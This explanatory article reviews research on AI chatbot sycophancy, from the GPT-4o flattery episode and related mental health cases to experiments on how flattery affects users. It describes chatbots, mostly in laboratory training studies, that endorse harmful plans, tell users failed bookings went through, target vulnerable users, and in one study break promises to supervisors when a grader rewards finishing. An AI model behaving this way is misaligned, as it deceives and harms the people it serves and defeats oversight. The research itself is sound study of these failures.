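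The worst outcomes involved people who returned to ChatGPT constantly. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The parents of one who died, a Californian teenager named Adam Raine, have sued OpenAI for wrongful death. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line to him, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

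These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but they can't show how often flattery harms people. HH was in use for only a few days, so most of the conversations must have involved other versions. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and the figures don't separate them from people it made worse.

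### Users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media judged it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users protested that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. GPT-4o may have comforted these users, made them dependent, or both, and the protests alone don't show which. In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could relax its restrictions. Customers can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

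That month, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that competition had never been so strong and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can fix a harmful behaviour and still feel commercial pressure to move back towards it. GPT-5's lack of flattery may not have caused the problem, though, since Google and others had also improved their chatbots.

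### A month of daily use

OpenAI had begun studying its users' emotional wellbeing before the HH update. In the autumn of 2024, its safety researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily in a month-long trial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a new voice mode, which sighed and paused for breath, prompted the research after some testers said they would miss it.

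Voice mode made no difference, which surprised the researchers. People with the worst mental and social outcomes used ChatGPT the most, on average. Their conversations also had more emotional content, and some included pet names or discussions of whether the chatbot was conscious.

Heavy use may have made people lonelier or more dependent, but lonely people may also have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial assigned people to voice or text at random, which allows the effects of those two to be compared. But people chose how many hours they used ChatGPT, so the trial can't isolate the effect of heavy use. It also ended before the April update and didn't compare a flattering chatbot with a frank one.

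### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, made that comparison. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies written by people for comparison.
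- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a quarrel and the community votes on who was wrong. In all of these posts, it had judged the writer to be at fault.
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

*AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a Reddit post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. The Reddit community answered that visitors should take their rubbish home, but ChatGPT blamed the park and called the poster "commendable" for having looked for a bin.

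The study's best-known result is that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The chart reproduced by The Decoder gives the differences in percentage points, from 38 for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 points higher on average, or about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A 49% relative increase would have brought it only to 58%.

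That rate leaves out replies that didn't take a clear side. A typical model took one in only about 885 of its 3,027 advice replies. Similarly, the models endorsed 47% of the statements describing harmful acts, such as forgery and lying, that they clearly judged. They clearly judged only about a fifth of these statements, so they explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten overall.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% by design, because the researchers chose posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Forum voters may also be harsher than most people, but Cheng and colleagues checked their results against the judgements of paid online workers and still found the models unusually favourable to the writer.

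Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepted that rewards based on users' preferences predictably lead to sycophancy, but questioned the use of highly rated comments as the standard of comparison. Meng argued that such comments may not represent real social life, where people also flatter one another (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

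In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their study had compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel. A close friend might be kinder, or might be franker because the friendship has to continue after the advice. Meng's objection matters for deciding how much agreement is too much, but it matters less for the study's experiments, which compared the effects of two kinds of chatbot reply.

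### After one flattering exchange

In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two chatbots over eight rounds. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial ones did.

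The table shows the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, reply style varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
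| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects are statistically significant. In the live chats, the most realistic test, flattered participants felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The effect on willingness to make amends could be small, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

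A warm, humanlike style made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no difference to these either, although they trusted it less than a reply they were told came from a person. Flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and many described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest.

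The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without advice, a serious limitation that the researchers acknowledge. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. They also measured people's intentions immediately after the exchange, so nobody knows how many went on to repair the relationship.

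### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers made the neutral version by adding a second step that removed validating language from its replies.

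Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as an equal to friends and family when they wanted advice. They spent no less time with other people, were no less humble about their opinions, and were in much the same general mood. The fall in satisfaction is small and wasn't one of the study's main outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

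In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which. The sycophantic one was the favourite of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

### A chatbot that flatters and still informs

Results were more favourable for other decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans tasks such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. After saying which way they were leaning, participants either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot. This was either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

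The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push them further apart. Even one-sided advice contained facts and counterarguments that people hadn't considered, and their answers became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Regular users may also have learned to discount the flattery.

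The extra-sycophantic chatbot removed most of this benefit. It supported the user's side in 77% of its arguments, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as those who had no chat. Flattery therefore affected decisions, but useful information offset it.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on quarrels, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism. A chatbot can also help more with a tax calculation than with a family argument, where it has heard only one side.

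The two studies disagree more directly about what people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference could be due to chance. People may like some validation but tire of more. If so, companies would have a reason to keep a moderate amount of flattery but not to keep increasing it. This could also explain why HH drew mockery while the milder GG became the default again.

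### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Whether chatbots have become less sycophantic since HH depends on what researchers measure. Overt praise has fallen in ChatGPT. A study cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) scored its intensity in long conversations, and the average fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Conlon and Schwardmann looked at one-sided arguments in 102 other models from 17 companies and found no significant change since 2024. Every model gave more arguments for the side the user leaned towards than against it.

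Klem and Peters tested four newer models on Reddit quarrels. They tested each model through both the public app and the API, which developers use to build their own software. They counted replies that validated the writer, softened criticism or accepted the writer's account of events. They also presented quarrels from each side in turn and counted how often a model told both people they weren't at fault.

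| Model | Sycophantic results through the API | Sycophantic results in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, possibly because companies add instructions there to make conversations warmer. Most research uses the API, so it may underestimate how much sycophancy the public sees. However, the totals include softened criticism, which is sometimes good manners. Telling both sides of a dispute that they are blameless is harder to defend. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in the app, while ChatGPT did it more often in the app.

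A chatbot may also start well and give in later. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press chatbots for a preferred answer over five messages. In one example, a team leader wants the chatbot to agree, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Across 390 scenarios, the eight models gave way or flattered in 26% to 64% of conversations. The rate was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the eight. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so tests with a single message would miss them.

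Those rates are higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failure and favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. Anthropic has studied real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was judging its own product, but it could see what people really ask.

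Much of the remaining sycophancy is easy to remove, but doing so can make replies colder. Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, then gave four of them an instruction that also asked for proportionate warmth. They measured coldness in 110 further scenarios, counting a reply as cold if it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared.

| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
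|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

This supports Meng's warning, and it may help explain why some people found GPT-5 cold. But it also shows that companies can make a chatbot that neither flatters users nor seems indifferent to them. The researchers adjusted the last instruction to suit their test, so it may work less well elsewhere. O'Brien reports a simpler method from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that turning a user's statement into a question makes a sycophantic reply less likely.

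Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone didn't make flattery more persuasive, but training a model to be warm can apparently make it flatter more. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test that added a user's wrong belief to a question and compared ordinary models with versions trained to be warm. The warm versions were more likely to agree with the mistake.

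### From approval to flattery and back

Together, these findings suggest a feedback loop. Users approve of flattery, and when a company trains a chatbot on that approval, the chatbot flatters more. Its users then become surer of themselves and more inclined to return, so they give more approval for the company to train on.

The best evidence from live use that users approve of flattery is HH's success in the A/B test, although HH also differed from its predecessor in other ways. The evidence that approval in turn leads to flattery is the explanation given by OpenAI, which was well placed to examine its training. Neither isolates the cause as well as an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

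Most sycophancy may begin before a chatbot is trained on people's approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). After the models had learned to imitate example replies, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models didn't learn from ChatGPT's thumbs data, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's account of HH. OpenAI also says its example replies can come from existing chatbots, so a new model might copy flattery that an older one learned from approval. In that case, removing the thumbs-up reward would leave much of the flattery in place.

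Only experiments have shown that flattery affects people's judgement and relationships; the other evidence consists of individual cases and correlations. *Characterizing the spiral* cites an analysis of real chat logs in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or deeply deluded people may have both talked for longer and drawn more endorsement.

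There is no direct evidence yet that flattery changes people in ways that lead them to reward more of it. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their mood after each conversation and their certainty stayed level or fell slightly. OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning people to a more or a less flattering chatbot for several months, then showing everyone the same mixture of frank and flattering replies. If people who had used the more flattering chatbot gave the flattering replies more thumbs-up than the others did, flattery would have changed the signal used to train the next model.

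## Laboratory tests: models trained on the approval of simulated people

Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT without its thumbs-up reward, but they can run a similar test on a small open model, with other language models in place of users. One model plays a person who asks for help and rates the answer, and another is the chatbot being trained. The researchers can train the chatbot, compare it with the original model, and repeat the training with one condition changed. Because the users are simulated, no real person will follow any dangerous advice the chatbot gives.

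The drawback is that simulated people approve of whatever their instructions and training lead them to, so the researchers decide in advance much of what the chatbot can gain by pleasing these simulated people.

### Thumbs-up in four kinds of conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They used Claude to write about 128,000 openings for conversations in four settings:

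- **Therapy:** The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or drinking, and gives higher ratings to a chatbot that supports the idea.
- **Booking:** The user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** The user is unsure whether to try something risky. Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
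- **Politics:** The user asks a question that reveals their own opinion.

In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the probability it gave to each rating to calculate an average:

reward = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that can learn from single replies labelled good or bad and doesn't need people to compare pairs of replies. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle began again.

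Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit talked about taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and described the theft as borrowing against future winnings. In the booking setting, the chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

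Some of these results follow from the design, since the simulated therapy users were built to reward encouragement. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail and for risky choices to always turn out well. The booking result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on an unusual user. Anyone who can't see the error will be happier to hear that they have a ticket, and may give a thumbs-up before learning that the booking failed.

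The experiments don't test the slow steering that Stuart Russell warned about in recommenders. The researchers tried rewarding the chatbot over as many as ten exchanges, but the training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than rewarding it over one or two.

### Singling out 2% of users

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues next made only some of the simulated therapy users vulnerable to such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their addiction while giving the others appropriate advice.

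An invented example shows why training favours this.

| How the chatbot behaves | Rating from ordinary users | Rating from vulnerable users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with vulnerable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Targeting earns the highest average, but only by 0.12 points, so a company watching the average rating would hardly notice the change.

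The chatbot also needs some way to tell vulnerable users from the others. If the chance that a user is vulnerable is p, encouragement gets an average rating of 9p + 2(1 − p) and frankness gets 3p + 8(1 − p). With these ratings, encouragement gets the higher average only when p is above 50%. In the main experiment, the chatbot had notes on each user's character that described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

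The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users from less obvious cues. When the only difference in the notes was the user's favourite colour, it learned to do this even faster. When the openings were identical and it had to rely on the conversation itself, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, so the tests don't show that such weak cues would be enough to single out a vulnerable group making up only 2% of users.

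The problem did not show up on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, where the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. It could also be absent from a sample of conversations. If a chatbot gave harmful replies to 2% of users in a tenth of their conversations, someone who read 300 conversations at random would have a 55% chance of finding no harmful replies.

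### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed examples from standard safety training into each round. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which the filter didn't flag as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still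 learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not much help either. When the researchers had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Competing for buyers, voters and likes

A company may also train a model to write for an audience, as publishers on Facebook learned to do by tracking how their posts performed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

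A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters from a dialogue dataset, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character commented on both versions and chose one.

El and Zou compared two ways of training on the results. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The losing version is discarded. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each audience member said about the two versions:

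loss = −log P(winning text) − the sum of log P(comment) over all 20 people

The next table shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's. No improvement would be 50%.

| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
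| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o then checked the texts for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged, with "RFT" for rejection fine-tuning and "TF" for text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen: original | Qwen: RFT | Qwen: TF | Llama: original | Llama: RFT | Llama: TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
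| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved disinformation in Llama's social media posts. With text feedback, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's posts but fell by more than a quarter in Llama's, although both models became more popular with the audience.

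Some of the increases are tiny. Llama's rise in misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more pitches in the 1,024 tested, and repeated checks of the original model's pitches varied by more than that. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation by over half but barely made its sales pitches more popular.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The check flagged only numbers that weren't in the source, so it would catch a post that changed "at least 78" deaths to 80, but not a false claim without a number.

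### The paper's headline figures

El and Zou's abstract pairs each gain with a harm, but two of the three pairs combine results from different training runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, where deception rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

The abstract's election figures combine results from two models trained in different ways. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. Qwen's vote share rose 2.4% in that run. The social media figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback, but the abstract leaves out that Llama's disinformation fell.

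The gains are percentage points above an even split in a test where every simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so they are also not increases in sales or votes.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again in every comparison. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The finding on populism is therefore the most reliable, although the check counted phrases such as "fight for the people", which many honest candidates use.

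Only the sales task was tested on real people. In 925 choices between pitches for 49 products, participants preferred those from Llama trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The choices came from 38 people, but the analysis treated each choice as independent, so the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is. The result also doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because they were misleading. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, that would be only one or two of the 49, so people must mostly have preferred something else about the writing.

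### What a model does when its grader's preferences change

In these experiments, a model learned behaviour that its audience happened to reward. A model might instead learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this strategy in four versions of o3, an older OpenAI model. The versions were saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training.

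The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is

grader gap = use of a style when the grader prefers it − use of the same style when the leadership prefers it

A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. It matters that the grader's preference conflicts with someone else's, because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style assuming that users want it too.

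The later versions followed the grader more, on average, across 14 sets of programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and the results were mixed on the other two. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and the leadership, changed much less.

The researchers then tested the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

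| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators. If a model behaves honestly mainly because its grader rewards honesty, a good score on an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading it.

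The method has some trouble detecting when a model favours users. To check it, the researchers trained a separate model to please users above everyone else, but on three of four sets of tasks the method showed that model leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of the model. Any constant bias towards the grader wouldn't explain why the gap grew between versions of o3. But o3's grader scored its work on tasks, and the study did not train any model on users' approval, so it can't show that rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings would have the same effect.

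### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users tend to be too easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and compared them with 31 language models given the same roles. On a 0 to 100 scale of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The models were more cooperative than people, wrote in a more uniform style, showed less frustration and rated the assistant more favourably. Real customers with their own money at stake might differ from the models even more.

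Uniformity among simulated users makes harm to a minority especially hard to find. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier work in which tests with simulated users hid differences between demographic groups. Williams and colleagues had to write vulnerable users into their experiment, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many such people exist.

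An assistant that improves with simulated users may also fail to improve with real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants. The copy trained with a model told to play a user scored better with that model, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. Training with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages raised this to 58.1%. Language models judged the replies during training, so the study tested the effect of realistic simulated conversation rather than of training on approval.

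El and Zou's sales gains did carry over to real people, perhaps because choosing between two short texts is much easier to simulate than a conversation. Suh and colleagues found that their more realistic simulator helped most with open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and had no clear benefit in mathematics or programming.

Even real people's past choices go out of date. At Meta, Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on choices that annotators made in later live chats, and it predicted them correctly only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. People used the chatbot 10.6% more when it was trained on conversations with its latest version instead of older ones. A simulated audience that stays the same throughout training does not reflect this change.

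### From the laboratory to real products

Williams and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward manipulation and the chatbot can recognise those users. The experiments can't show how often this happens in a commercial chatbot. The main ones rewarded only approval, while OpenAI combined thumbs-up feedback with other rewards in the GPT-4o update.

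Williams and colleagues cite some related evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and programming questions. Those judges, however, were not ordinary users seeking help with their own lives.

A chatbot company could run a stronger test, without exposing anyone to the result, by training two copies of a model on the same past conversations, with users' thumbs-up as a reward for only one. Both copies would answer the same questions, accompanied by notes from different kinds of users. Independent reviewers would judge the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. If the copy trained on approval gave worse advice only to people who seemed dependent on it, that would be direct evidence of targeting.

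Live trials could come next in areas where facts are easy to check. A travel company could randomly assign customers to one of the two copies and count how many of the bookings reported by each copy were real. A shop could do the same with product descriptions, recording returns and complaints as well as sales. The trials would need to span several rounds of retraining, because the manipulation in the simulations became more extreme as training went on.
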